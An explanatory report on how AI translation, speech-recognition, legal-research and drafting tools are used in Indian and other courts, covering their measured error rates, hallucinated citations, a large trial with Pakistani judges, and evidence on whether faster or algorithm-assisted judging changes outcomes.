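PANINI, the translation tool in the pilot system Digital Courts 2.1, could do more harm because it translates judges' orders in live cases. The Bureau says only that PANINI supports translation and "linguistic structuring". If the tailor from the earlier example received a translated order giving him 90 days to file his defence when the original gave him 30, he could lose by default through no fault of his own. The judge who signed the order is supposed to stay in control of the text but can't check a translation into a language they don't read.

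### What the quality scores measure

Researchers usually score translation software with BLEU, which compares its output with a human translation of the same text. BLEU counts how many of the output's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also appear in the human version. The formula is:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. B is a penalty for output shorter than the human version. It equals e^(1 − r/c) for such output, where r is the length of the human version and c the length of the output, and 1 otherwise.

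Suppose the human translation is "The court did not grant bail to the accused". The table scores two possible machine translations of the sentence.

| Machine translation | Meaning | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The court did grant bail to the accused | Reversed | 61 |
| The court refused bail to the accused | Correct | 37 |

The first output is missing only one word, so nearly all its sequences match. The second is a good translation, but "refused" breaks up the matching sequences. Researchers calculate BLEU over thousands of sentences, which makes it useful for comparing similar systems, but a high score doesn't show that a translation is safe to use in court.

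### How well software translates Indian legal texts

*Evaluation of LLM for English to Hindi Legal Domain Machine Translation Systems* (Singh, Kumar and Ekbal, 2025) is the broadest recent test for Hindi. It tested 37 systems on 5,000 sentences from legal documents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest BLEU score, 33.35. Two language experts also rated the 20 best systems on accuracy and fluency. Gemini got the highest rating, 84.67 out of 100, and the lowest was 76.74.

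An average rating like this can hide the errors that matter most in court. A fluent translation that omits a "not" may still get a respectable score. The researchers also report a significant drop in quality on sentences of 36 to 54 words, though they don't give separate scores for them. That is worrying because legal documents often contain long sentences.

A month later, *Findings of the JUST-NLP 2025 Shared Task* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher scores on the same 5,000 sentences. Seven teams trained models on 50,000 pairs of legal sentences in English and Hindi. The best team scored 51.61 with a fairly small open model from Meta.

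That looks like a large improvement over Gemini, but some of it may be style. A model trained on 50,000 translations learns which of several correct words the translators prefer, and using those words raises its BLEU score. But in Switzerland, *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025), which also checked its evaluation against legal experts, found that training small models on Swiss legal texts improved them considerably but still left them behind the best general LLMs.

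Translation edit rate, another score from the Hindi contest, gives a rough idea of how much work remains for a human editor. It is the number of words someone would have to insert, delete, replace or move to make the machine's translation match the human one, divided by the length of the human one. The winning system's rate was 37%, or about 37 edits for every 100 words. A real editor would make fewer, because many of the differences are acceptable synonyms, but would still have to read every sentence in both languages.

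Both Hindi tests covered only translation from English to Hindi, but the work that matters most for appeals is translating testimony from Hindi-speaking courts into English. The contest also scored each sentence separately, so its results don't show whether a system used the same word for "licensee" on page 3 and page 90. Neither test names SUVAS or PANINI among its systems. The general LLMs date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but that would be little evidence of how well the courts' installed systems perform.

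### Smaller languages

Mizo has about 830,000 speakers and is an official language of the north-eastern state of Mizoram. It isn't among the 22 languages India's Constitution lists for official support, so most Indian translation projects leave it out. For *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation*, Singh, Boyshana and colleagues (2026) had professional translators produce 13,168 sentence pairs from court judgments. The researchers trained a Meta model on most of these and tested it on 1,000 others.

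Training raised the model's BLEU score from 20.31 to 27.47. The model scored 34.05 on sentences with abbreviations, because Mizo translators keep English abbreviations and the model could copy them. It scored only 19.71 on sentences chosen for their legal terms, where it had to find Mizo words.

The researchers examined 230 sentences chosen for their legal terms. In 50 of them, the software left a word in English that the human translator had translated into Mizo. That makes a judgment harder to read, but a reader can see the English word and ask what it means. In five others, the software chose a Mizo word that changed the legal meaning, such as "troublemaker" for "accused", and in two it dropped a clause. A Mizo reader would have no reason to suspect these seven serious errors, which affect about 3% of the sentences examined.

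Assamese has many more speakers, but software has similar problems with it. For *AssamLegalTrans* (2026), Singh, Baruah and colleagues trained and tested models on more than 55,000 sentence pairs. Training improved translation quality significantly, but legal terms, names and abbreviations remained difficult. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in Indian languages, reports a related problem with commercial products. Two Google translation tools handled legal and political terms inconsistently, so the researchers switched to an OpenAI model.

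### How "leave granted" became a holiday

Supreme Court judge K.V. Viswanathan described the best-known mistranslation in Indian law. He said in court on 12 August 2024 that AI had once translated "leave granted" into Hindi as "chhutti sweekaar", or "holiday approved", according to Dhumale (2024), in *Supreme Court Highlights Errors Of Artificial Intelligence*. Justice B.R. Gavai, sitting beside him, said he had seen a similar version. Bar and Bench's *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (2026) reports that Viswanathan told the story again at an arbitration conference and said the error was in the translation of his first judgment as a Supreme Court judge.

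In the Supreme Court, "leave" means permission to appeal. The court can reject a request for permission without giving reasons, but once it grants leave, it has to hear a full appeal and explain its decision. A litigant who read the Hindi version would have missed the main news in the opening line, that the court had agreed to hear the appeal. The story is reliable because Viswanathan saw the error himself. But the reports don't name the software, so the error isn't evidence about SUVAS.

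Errors that make sense are more dangerous than absurd ones, such as a holiday in the first line of a judgment, because readers are less likely to notice them. In a case about a teacher's job, the Supreme Court found that a translation used "re-establishment" instead of "reinstatement", according to LawChakra's *Supreme Court Slams Wrong Translation in Teacher’s Job Case*. Reinstatement means getting the job back, so the error made an important paragraph meaningless. The lawyer then had to file the original order again with an official translation. It isn't clear that software made this mistake, but CourtBook reports that one of the judges, J.K. Maheshwari, called machine translation inadequate without a manual check.

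A glossary can prevent some of these errors. In November 2025 the Kerala High Court published one with 6,375 legal terms in Malayalam, according to Onmanorama's *Kerala HC launches Malayalam legal glossary, voice-to-text platform to record witness statements* (2025). Software could use such a list to flag any translation that lacks the approved term. But a glossary alone doesn't show which meaning a word has in a particular sentence. If a teacher sues because her school refused her maternity leave, "leave" means time off, but the same judgment may begin with "leave granted", where it means permission.

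### How a court records testimony

When a witness testifies in an Indian trial court, the judge writes the answers by hand or dictates them to a typist, and everyone waits while the judge or typist catches up. The record is often a summary in the judge's words. In serious criminal cases, Indian law requires courts to read the finished record back to the witness and correct it if necessary, and someone has to interpret it if the witness doesn't understand the language it is written in.

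Handwritten depositions can create more work years later, when a case is appealed. In a 2024 case, the Kerala High Court said that staff have to prepare a readable copy of each one before the file goes to the appeal judges. The court said that long sessions of writing often leave illegible records, and urged trial courts to adopt speech recognition or similar technology "without further delay", according to Verdictum.

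The state then tested Adalat AI, which turns speech into text as a witness speaks. The pilot began in February 2025 in four courts in Ernakulam district. One of them hears cases of sexual violence against women and children, according to LiveLaw's *Kerala High Court Makes AI-Based Transcription Tool Mandatory* (2025). On 27 September the High Court ordered every trial court in the state to use the tool from November.

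*Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool* (Pratap, 2025) describes what the order requires. Courts must record testimony mainly with Adalat AI, and need approval to use another tool if it fails. They must upload the signed record to the case system once that feature is available, so that parties and lawyers can read it. An official in each district must report every month on how courts are recording testimony. Judges and staff must report problems to the company and copy the High Court.

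Letting the parties read the record online is an improvement because they can notice an error while the witness is still available. But none of the four directions, as Pratap reports them, requires courts to keep the audio or count mistakes. The monthly reports could show that every court in Kerala uses the software without showing whether it works.

### Dictation and Supreme Court transcripts

ASR-SHRUTI, the dictation tool in Digital Courts 2.1, has an easier task because it transcribes only one speaker, the judge, who can use the same microphone every day. The judge also knows what the order should say and can correct it before signing, so nobody else has to guess what the speaker meant. A judge who is tired or in a hurry can still miss a mistake.

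A product called TERES transcribes arguments before the Supreme Court's largest benches and shows the text on courtroom screens as the lawyers speak. According to the Press Information Bureau, the court is gradually extending transcription to ordinary hearing days, and people check the final version. Transcription makes these hearings more open but has little to do with delay. The Supreme Court's experience is also weak evidence that speech recognition will work in trial courts, because its lawyers mostly speak English into microphones and a mistake in the transcript of an argument doesn't change the evidence. In a trial court, the software may have to transcribe a frightened witness speaking a local dialect under a noisy ceiling fan while two lawyers interrupt.

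### How often speech recognition gets words wrong

The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words missed + words added) ÷ words spoken

Indian courts already use these tools but do not seem to have published this rate for testimony by accent, dialect or noise level. England's courts service announced a study in April 2026 of whether AI transcripts are accurate enough for legal use, according to AI Spectrum India's *Ministry of Justice Explores AI Transcription to Boost Court Transparency* (2026). The service wants cheaper transcripts because victims can pay hundreds or even thousands of pounds for the record of a hearing.

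Speech recognition can be much less accurate for some speakers than for others. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial systems on interviews with Americans and found an average error rate of 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. Speech recognition has improved a lot since then, so these rates are out of date. But a similar gap could easily appear in India, because software makes more mistakes with kinds of speech that are rare in its training data. An average error rate for Malayalam could hide a much higher rate for fishermen on the coast or people from the hill tribes.

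### How much time does transcription save?

Adalat AI's co-founder told a news agency that many lower courts have no stenographer, so slow typing can stretch a witness's testimony over several days, according to The Tribune. The company has an interest in selling its product, but ThePrint also reports that judges used to lose time to dictation and repeated corrections.

ICTworks, a technology blog, goes much further and says that early users report case timelines 30% to 50% shorter. It gives no source, and the claim is hard to believe. In the bounced-cheque cases that Mohapatra and colleagues followed, most of the time went on getting both sides to court. Even if software had eliminated the trial time, the cases would have been only 23% shorter.

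A randomised trial may give a better answer. J-PAL's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity* describes a pilot of Adalat AI in Odisha in which researchers randomly assigned 80 courtrooms to get the software or go without it. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such experiments, plans to follow the pilot with a statewide trial but has not published results. Adalat AI already works in more than 4,000 courtrooms in nine states, so courts have adopted the tool well before its effects are known. In the trial, researchers should check a sample of the records against audio as well as count decisions.

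The time saved depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose a witness gives 1,500 words of testimony. A typist typing 40 words a minute needs about 38 minutes. With speech recognition, the witness finishes in ten minutes at a normal speaking pace, but someone then has to find and fix the mistakes, at 15 seconds each. The table leaves out the final reading to the witness, which takes the same time either way.

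| Word error rate | Mistakes to fix | Total time | Compared with the typist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 45 | 21 minutes | 16 minutes faster |
| 5% | 75 | 29 minutes | 9 minutes faster |
| 10% | 150 | 48 minutes | 10 minutes slower |

Under these assumptions, the software stops saving time at an error rate of about 7%. It would save more time in a court where the judge writes everything by hand, and less in one with an excellent stenographer. It could also speed up a schoolteacher's testimony but slow down a labourer's if a strong accent raises the error rate above the threshold. A judge running late would be tempted to skip the corrections, which would leave the labourer with a less accurate record.

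### Catching the errors that matter

In Malayalam, "kandu" means "saw" and "kandilla" means "did not see". If a witness to a theft case trails off at the end of "kandilla", the software may record that she saw the theft. In a statement of 1,500 words, that mistake adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, but it could send someone to prison. Spelling and grammar checks won't catch it because both versions are correct sentences.

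Reading the record back to the witness is the best chance to catch an error, because she knows what she saw. A clerk has to read it aloud, slowly, from the text that will go into the file. If the court just shows her a screen and asks for a signature, a witness who can't read will sign whatever is there. Her signature makes any error harder to challenge, since the other side can say she approved the record.

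Keeping the audio helps when someone discovers the problem later. Suppose the accused appeals three years after the trial and his lawyer says that the witness denied seeing the theft. The appeal court can settle the question in a few minutes if it has a recording, but otherwise it has only the signed text. Storage is cheap, since an hour of compressed speech takes about 15 megabytes. However, courts need to control access strictly, especially to recordings of children and victims of sexual violence.

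Audio could also improve on records written or typed by hand. When an Odia-speaking migrant worker testifies in Kerala through an interpreter, a handwritten record preserves only what the judge understood from the interpreter. With a recording, an Odia speaker could later check the interpretation against the worker's own words. Typists and judges can drop a "not" too, and until now there has usually been no way to prove the mistake.

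The witness can't help with a translation made years later for an appeal. The court then needs someone who reads both languages to compare the texts, starting with negations, numbers, dates and legal terms. Both sides should receive the original alongside the translation, because the side that an error hurts has the strongest reason to find it. A second translation system can help by translating the English back into Malayalam. If "did not see" comes back as "saw", a translator knows which passage to check. However, two systems with similar training may make the same mistake.

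These checks will miss some errors, probably more in languages with few qualified checkers. A court can find out where by choosing a few recordings at random each month and having a person transcribe them without seeing the software's version. It should calculate separate error rates for each language and for speakers with different accents, and go back to a typist for any group whose rate is too high. For Mizo, or for a tribal language with no written legal vocabulary, courts may need to keep a human interpreter and a typist for years after the Malayalam courts have stopped needing them.

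## Do AI research and drafting tools save judges time?

Once the testimony is on record, a judge still has to read the file, find the applicable law and write the order. Trial judges in Pakistan, whose courts grew out of the same colonial system as India's, spend an average of 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*). A tool that cut this work by a quarter would free about four hours a week, but the judge would have to spend some of that time checking its output.

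### What SUPACE and LegRAA do with a case file

SUPACE, the older of India's two research tools for judges, does more than find precedents. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, it also summarises the case record, lists the issues and produces drafts that the judge can edit. LegRAA does similar work with an LLM. Going by their description, it would handle the cloth supplier's case roughly like this:

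1. The judge opens the file, which holds the supplier's claim, her invoices and the tailor's defence that she sued too late.
2. LegRAA extracts the main facts, such as the date of each invoice.
3. It identifies the legal questions, including when the time limit for suing began to run.
4. It searches more than 36,000 Supreme Court judgments for cases on those questions and traces how the law has developed.
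5. It gives the judge a brief, a summary arranged by issue and a list of precedents.

A trial judge has to follow the state's High Court as well as the Supreme Court. If LegRAA searches only Supreme Court judgments, it could miss the ruling that decides the tailor's case.

Bhaskar and colleagues wrote in November 2025 as if judges were already using LegRAA, but it was still a pilot eight months later. They also write that SUPACE reduces the time judges spend on routine research, but give no measurement. A third tool, AI Saransh, summarizes the parties' written arguments. The courts do not seem to have published the number of users, the minutes saved or the error rate for any of the three.

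### Why a real case can still be the wrong one

One American judge's law clerk wrote a memo and then asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026).

JudgeGPT, the assistant that Mehmood and colleagues built for Pakistan's trial courts, uses RAG to prevent this. Its collection holds 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes, which the developers cut into passages of roughly 750 words. When a judge asks a question, the software turns it into search terms and ranks the passages with BM25, a formula that scores passages higher if they contain the search terms, especially rare terms. The LLM receives the ten highest-ranked passages and is instructed to cite only the cases it has been given. Footnotes link each citation to its passage.

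Keyword search of this kind is decades old but still hard to beat. *LegalAssist* (Goyal, 2026) tested several search methods on a set of Indian judgments, and the keyword method BM25 did best. Newer methods that match passages by meaning did not consistently improve the results.

Suppose the judge in the supplier's case asks when the time limit begins for an unpaid invoice. The best-matching passage comes from a real judgment and sets out one lawyer's argument that time runs only from the day the buyer refuses to pay. The court rejected that argument three pages later, in a passage the search didn't pick. The LLM then cites the case for a rule the court refused to adopt. The case exists, the link works and the quotation is accurate, so the judge will find the mistake only by reading on.

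Goyal's system adds sensible checks. It looks for signs that a precedent is out of date, tests whether the cited passage supports the sentence that relies on it, and gives no answer when the evidence is weak. But the second check could easily miss the mistake about the time limit, because the passage does contain the rule.

Stanford researchers measured such errors in commercial research tools in 2024. Bhaskar and colleagues report that two of the tools gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research more than 34%. Those rates are out of date, because the companies have updated their products and today's LLMs are far better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Schwarcz and colleagues, describes a later experiment with law students that supports the case for RAG. Students using a RAG tool produced about as many invented sources as students working without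 AI, while those using an LLM without a legal search produced more.

Missing cases are harder to catch than wrong ones. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) points out that a lawyer can check a citation against the record but can't tell from an answer that the tool missed a binding ruling. The only way to find the ruling is to redo the research, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. Williams also notes that researchers have measured how often particular tools fail but not how often people catch the failures.

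### Summaries, highlights and drafts

Worledge and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2024 that gave early evidence on whether AI saves time. In one, 206 law students worked on legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighting the important passages cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone neither saved time nor improved the work. In the other, 59 law students did drafting assignments. Those with GPT-4 were much faster, and the quality of their work changed little or not at all.

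A likely reason for the difference is that a highlight takes the reader to the original words, while a careful reader of a summary still goes back to the document. The Default Assistant, which helped law students review debt cases faster and more accurately, also pointed them to the relevant page.

Summaries worked better in a pilot by Britain's Home Office with the officials who decide asylum claims. In its 2025 evaluation, the Home Office estimated that a tool that summarises interview transcripts saved 23 minutes a case, and one that searches policy documents saved 37 minutes. But it removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Officials save the most time with a summary when they read less of the interview. A judge who has to weigh a witness's exact words can't safely skip parts of the transcript, though a summary could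 still help the judge recall a file after a three-month adjournment.

### The trial with 1,559 Pakistani judges

Mehmood and colleagues ran the largest experiment on judges so far. Working with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy, they randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half the national total, into three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and specific training | 1,197 | Yes | Six 90-minute classes on using JudgeGPT |
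| Tool and general training | 180 | Yes | A general course on law and technology |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

Specific training greatly increased judges' use of the tool. By week 40, judges who had taken the specific classes had sent more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for those who had the tool and the general course. The classes also led judges to request more summaries and improvements to their own text, and to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, where hallucination is more likely. A court that provides the tool without such classes should therefore expect little from it.

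The researchers had no records of how many cases each judge decided, so they compared districts. In a district where 20% of the judges received the tool and the specific training in March 2024, courts resolved about 1,848 (6.3%) more cases that year than they otherwise would have. Appeals did not rise.

If the trained judges, a fifth of the total, produced the whole increase, each of them must have resolved about 32% more cases. The average judge was deciding 115 cases a month, so this would be more than 400 extra cases a year from about 200 prompts. Each prompt would have had to produce about two extra decisions, which is hard to believe of any drafting tool.

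Something other than the software probably explains much of the gain. Judges volunteered for the trial, so districts with many trained judges were usually those where many had signed up, and these courts may have been about to improve anyway. The researchers adjusted for the number of judges and vacancies, but that would not remove this difference. They found that districts with many and few trained judges looked similar before the training, but they have only one year of court records from after it.

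The control group also took its course in early 2025, after those records end. The 2024 figures therefore compare judges who had a tool, classes and the national academy's attention with judges who had none of these. Lessons in organising a judgment might have helped even without an LLM.

Judges with JudgeGPT did not report spending noticeably more or less time on research. If the tool made them faster, they seem to have used the time saved to finish more cases. More overloaded courts may not see the same gain, because the average judge in the trial had only 143 pending cases, compared with about 2,200 for a district judge in India.

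The evidence on quality is thin. The appeal figures cover only appeals within the trial courts, because reversals by higher courts can take years. The researchers also used an LLM to compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later one better in 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and specific training, and 42% for the control group. This difference was not statistically significant in one test, and an LLM may give higher ratings to text that another LLM helped to write. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the LLM's ratings 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. But these comparisons measured how well judges explained their decisions, not whether the decisions were right.

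About a fifth of the prompts asked JudgeGPT to do something close to judging, such as assessing what the right decision was or writing the reasoning with little input from the judge. Saving time that way counts against the tool on the fourth test of distortion, which is whether the judge still decides.

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* argues that the gains are probably a minimum, because JudgeGPT ran on the old GPT-4. A newer model would certainly write better drafts, but that wouldn't settle the main doubt, which is whether the software caused the extra decisions.

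### How many judges use these tools

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, drawn in late 2025, of whom 112 replied. Just over 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so at least once a week. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft orders, judgments or other documents filed in a case.

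The survey may slightly overstate how many judges use AI. LawNext reports that 50.9% said they did not use it in their work when asked what they used it for, although only 38.4% had said they never used any of the listed tools. With so few replies, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, and the 390 judges who didn't answer may use AI more or less than those who did. Use has probably grown since the survey.

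More judges had used Westlaw's AI research service (38.4%) than any other tool. An earlier version had the highest error rate in the Stanford tests. Judges may trust the service because they have used Westlaw's ordinary database for years. But that database contains real cases, while the AI service writes new sentences about them, which can be wrong.

The National Center for State Courts, an American research organisation, questioned judges who had adopted AI early. These judges found it most useful for administrative work, such as planning training events and drafting speeches, rather than for deciding cases, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Some also used it to summarise long filings.

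India does not seem to have a comparable survey. Bhaskar and colleagues give only individual examples, such as a judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court who asked ChatGPT about the law on bail and another who used it to understand a satellite positioning system in a land dispute. The Pakistani trial suggests that unofficial use could be much wider. In its follow-up survey, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said they often used generative AI. These judges had all volunteered for a technology course, so the share among all Pakistani judges is probably lower. Still, judges in an Indian court that is waiting for the LegRAA pilot to finish may already be using public chatbots.

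### Invented cases in filings and in orders

A public database has recorded more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination in legal cases, according to Williams. It includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so we can't calculate an error rate from it. The total also combines lawyers' and judges' mistakes, which have very different consequences.

When a lawyer cites an invented case, the other side and the judge both have a chance to catch it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York court fined lawyers $5,000 after they stood by fake rulings that the judge had questioned. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado court found nearly 30 defective citations in one filing. Some of the cited cases did not exist, and the filing misquoted real cases or credited them with principles they did not contain. A Delhi court found invented quotations from invented cases in pleadings that a lawyer had drafted with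 ChatGPT. Each of these mistakes wasted time because somebody had to search for material that did not exist.

A judge's mistake is harder to catch because an order takes effect as soon as the judge signs it. Bhaskar and colleagues describe a trial judge in Karnataka who used an AI tool to draft parts of a judgment that cited non-existent precedents. India's Income Tax Appellate Tribunal had to recall an order for a similar reason. In the United States, federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate both withdrew faulty orders in July 2025. They later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk Perplexity in the other, and that the drafts had been issued before the usual review.

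A judge can also adopt a lawyer's error. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that one side's lawyer had apparently drafted and that relied on cases that did not exist. The state's appeals court threw out the order in June 2025.

Few errors by judges are known, but judges' errors are probably undercounted more than lawyers' errors. A lawyer's opponent is paid to look for weaknesses in a filing. After a judgment, only the loser has much reason to check the citations, and the loser may not be able to pay someone to do it.

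### Minutes saved, minutes spent

The time that a drafting tool saves the court system on an average order is:

net saving = drafting time saved − checking time − (extra mistakes per order × share appealed × time per appeal)

Suppose a tool saves 25 minutes on an order that cites three precedents, and the judge needs four minutes to read the relevant part of each one. Suppose also that repeating the search to find missed precedents takes another 20 minutes, and that an appeal and rehearing take 300 minutes of judges' time. The table compares several ways of working, using invented error rates because nobody has measured how many mistakes judges miss.

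| Type of order | Drafting minutes saved | Checking minutes | Extra mistakes per 100 orders | Net minutes if all mistakes are appealed | Net minutes if one in ten is appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine order with no precedents | 10 | 3 | 1 | +4 | +7 |
| Three precedents, judge reads each | 25 | 12 | 2 | +7 | +12 |
| Three precedents, no checking | 25 | 0 | 10 | −5 | +22 |
| Three precedents, judge reads each and repeats the search | 25 | 32 | 1 | −10 | −7 |

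Careful checking would save judges more time than no checking if the losing side appealed every mistake, but most people don't appeal. Pakistan's trial courts had about 19 appeals for every 1,000 resolved cases. When only one mistake in ten leads to an appeal, a judge saves the most time by checking nothing, even though ten in every hundred litigants receive a faulty order and nine of those orders stand.

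The incentive is even stronger for an individual judge, because the trial judge saves the full 25 minutes while other judges spend most of the 300 minutes on the appeal. A court that measures only how many cases judges close would record the careless judge as its most productive.

Routine orders are the safest place to save time because they need little research and a judge can check them quickly. An order that adjourns a hearing or extends a deadline involves no precedent that an LLM could get wrong. But courts already use templates for much of this work, so an LLM may save only another minute or two per order.

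For longer judgments, software can speed up the checking. A program can look up every cited case in an official database within seconds and check that each quotation appears in the case cited. That would catch nearly all invented citations before the judge signs, and the judge could use the four minutes per case to find out what the court held.

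## Does deciding faster, or with an algorithm's advice, change who wins?

A judge who finishes more cases with a drafting tool may also decide some of them differently. The Pakistani trial's evidence on quality was too limited to show whether this happens. Better evidence comes from courts that sped up or became overloaded for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Senegal's four-month deadline

A 2013 decree in Senegal gave civil and commercial judges four months to complete the pre-trial stage, in which the parties assemble their evidence. It also let judges reject a case at the first hearing if the evidence was poor. *The Speed of Justice* (Kondylis and Stein, 2021) followed 5,297 cases in Dakar's main trial court. The court's six chambers adopted the decree at different times over five months, so the researchers could separate its effect from changes that affected the whole court.

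Pre-trial had taken 157 days on average, and the decree cut this by 46 days. Judges held fewer hearings and more often warned the parties that an adjournment would be the last.

The researchers found no loss of quality. Judges sent cases back for more evidence no more often than before. Their written reasons were as long as before and cited as many articles of law. The parties were no more likely to say they would appeal.

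These are reasonable signs of care, though a long judgment full of citations can still be wrong. They also probably miss the people the reform hurt most, because most of the quality measures cover only cases that reached the decision stage. The share of cases that judges rejected at the first hearing rose by 17 percentage points, and a claimant whose invoices were still with an accountant that day could lose at once. If each of those cases would otherwise have taken the average 157 days, the extra rejections account for about 27 of the 46 days saved. But under the old rules, a judge might have held months of hearings and then decided on the same thin evidence. Delay was also costly for both sides. Kondylis and Stein estimate that a firm's monthly revenue fell by 3% to 5% for every 100 days its case spent in pre-trial.

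The decree mostly removed waiting and repeated hearings. It did not shorten the time judges took to reach decisions, which is where a drafting tool saves time. The study is therefore good evidence for firm deadlines but weaker evidence for faster drafting.

### What a flood of cases does to the others

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Justice Department rushed through a backlog of deportation appeals, and tens of thousands of those cases went on to the federal appeal courts. Most went to the two courts that cover New York and the western states, where caseloads rose by more than 40%.

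Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, studied civil appeals unrelated to deportation in the same two courts, such as contract and copyright disputes. Before the surge, judges overturned at least part of the trial court's ruling in about 10% of civil appeals in the New York court and 13% in the western one. Three years into the surge, both rates had fallen by about four percentage points, while the rate in the other appeal courts stayed level. If the appeals were no weaker than before, roughly a third of the people who would have won before the surge were now losing.

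Something similar had happened at the New York court in the late 1990s, when five of its 13 seats were vacant. Reversals fell as judges left and recovered once the Senate filled four of the seats. A change in the law is unlikely to explain a fall and a rebound within about two years.

Huang does not claim that all the missing reversals were mistakes. An appeal judge with too little time might introduce errors by second-guessing the trial judge, so leaving more rulings alone could be sensible. Huang also warns that another surge might have a different effect.

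A recent attempt to confirm the finding was inconclusive. *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* (Howell, 2026) reproduced Huang's result with Huang's data but not with another database of opinions. Howell also studied 24 state appeal courts to see whether adding judges raised the reversal rate. Each new judge was associated with a rise of half a percentage point, but the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.3. Only four of the courts had gained four or more judges at once, and the software's classifications of the opinions by outcome differed from a manual check about 14% of the time. Huang's result remains the better evidence, but it comes from only two courts.

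Overloaded appeal courts also make it harder to test AI in trial courts. Suppose a tool helps trial judges decide 20% more cases, and 20% more appeals follow. If the appeal judges are then too busy to look closely, they will overturn a smaller share, and the trial judges will seem to have become more accurate. Researchers should therefore have independent lawyers review a random sample of the trial judges' decisions.

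Overload affects criminal cases too. In *Resource Constraints and the Criminal Justice System*, Yang (2016) studied vacancies in the US federal trial courts. Judges might leave because their court is busy, which would bias a simple comparison, so Yang used vacancies that arose when a judge died or reached pension age. When courts were short of judges, prosecutors dropped more cases. The defendants they prosecuted were more likely to plead guilty and less likely to go to prison, probably because prosecutors offered better deals to avoid a trial. With a tenth of the posts vacant, there were about 1,000 fewer prison inmates a year, a fall of 1.5%.

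Some people may well have deserved that leniency, but defendants jailed before trial became more likely to be sentenced to prison. In an earlier draft, Yang also found that the gains went mainly to defendants who could pay for their own lawyer.

The draft found no significant increase in delay. American law generally requires a federal trial within 70 days of a formal charge, so a shortage of judges changed plea bargains instead of waiting times. Indian courts can let cases wait much longer, so the shortage there shows up clearly in the backlog. It may also be changing outcomes, but nobody seems to have measured whether Indian judges with longer case lists refuse bail or dismiss claims more often.

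### What to compare a tool with

Judges in overloaded courts have only a few minutes for each hearing, and evidence from America suggests that this time pressure already changes who wins. A tool should be compared with these judges, because nearly any tool looks bad next to a careful judge with plenty of time.

Judges with enough time are inconsistent too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on human and automated decisions, reports extreme differences between judges in asylum cases, even where courts assign the cases at random. It also cites evidence of anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. A fair test therefore compares the court as it is with the same court using the tool, on the same kinds of case.

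This argument is right, but supporters of a tool can misuse it. Suppose an overloaded court wrongly refuses bail to 100 of every 1,000 applicants, and with a tool it wrongly refuses 80. The court makes fewer mistakes, but the old ones may have been spread across many judges, while most of the 80 affect people whose papers are in Assamese, because the software reads Assamese badly. Someone unlucky with one judge can hope that a different judge will disagree on appeal, but that hope is much smaller if every court uses the same software.

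Even if the tool would help a court, something else might help more. If the money for the software could hire more judges, a fair test has to include a court that hired them. Otherwise a government could leave posts empty for years and then justify almost any tool by pointing to how badly the remaining judges were coping.

### Do judges follow a risk score?

Long before LLMs, American courts gave judges risk scores to help them decide whom to release before trial. One, the Public Safety Assessment, uses facts such as a person's age and criminal record to estimate how likely they are to miss court or commit a new crime if released.

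*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by the statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues, reported early results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw the score in some cases and not in others. Seeing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or the defendants' later behaviour. The results suggested, but did not establish, that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

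The average effect can be small even if judges used the score. Suppose the score matches what the judge would have done anyway in 80 of 100 cases, and the judge follows it in a quarter of the other 20. The score then changes five decisions. If three of those people are jailed instead of released and two are released instead of jailed, the share of people in jail rises by only one percentage point, although five people had a different result.

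The trial's design may also have affected how the judge responded. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how a judge's tendency to follow predictions can depend on which cases in an experiment include a prediction. A judge who sees a score in half of all cases still gets practice deciding cases without it. That practice stops after a full rollout, so a trial could understate how much judges will eventually rely on the score.

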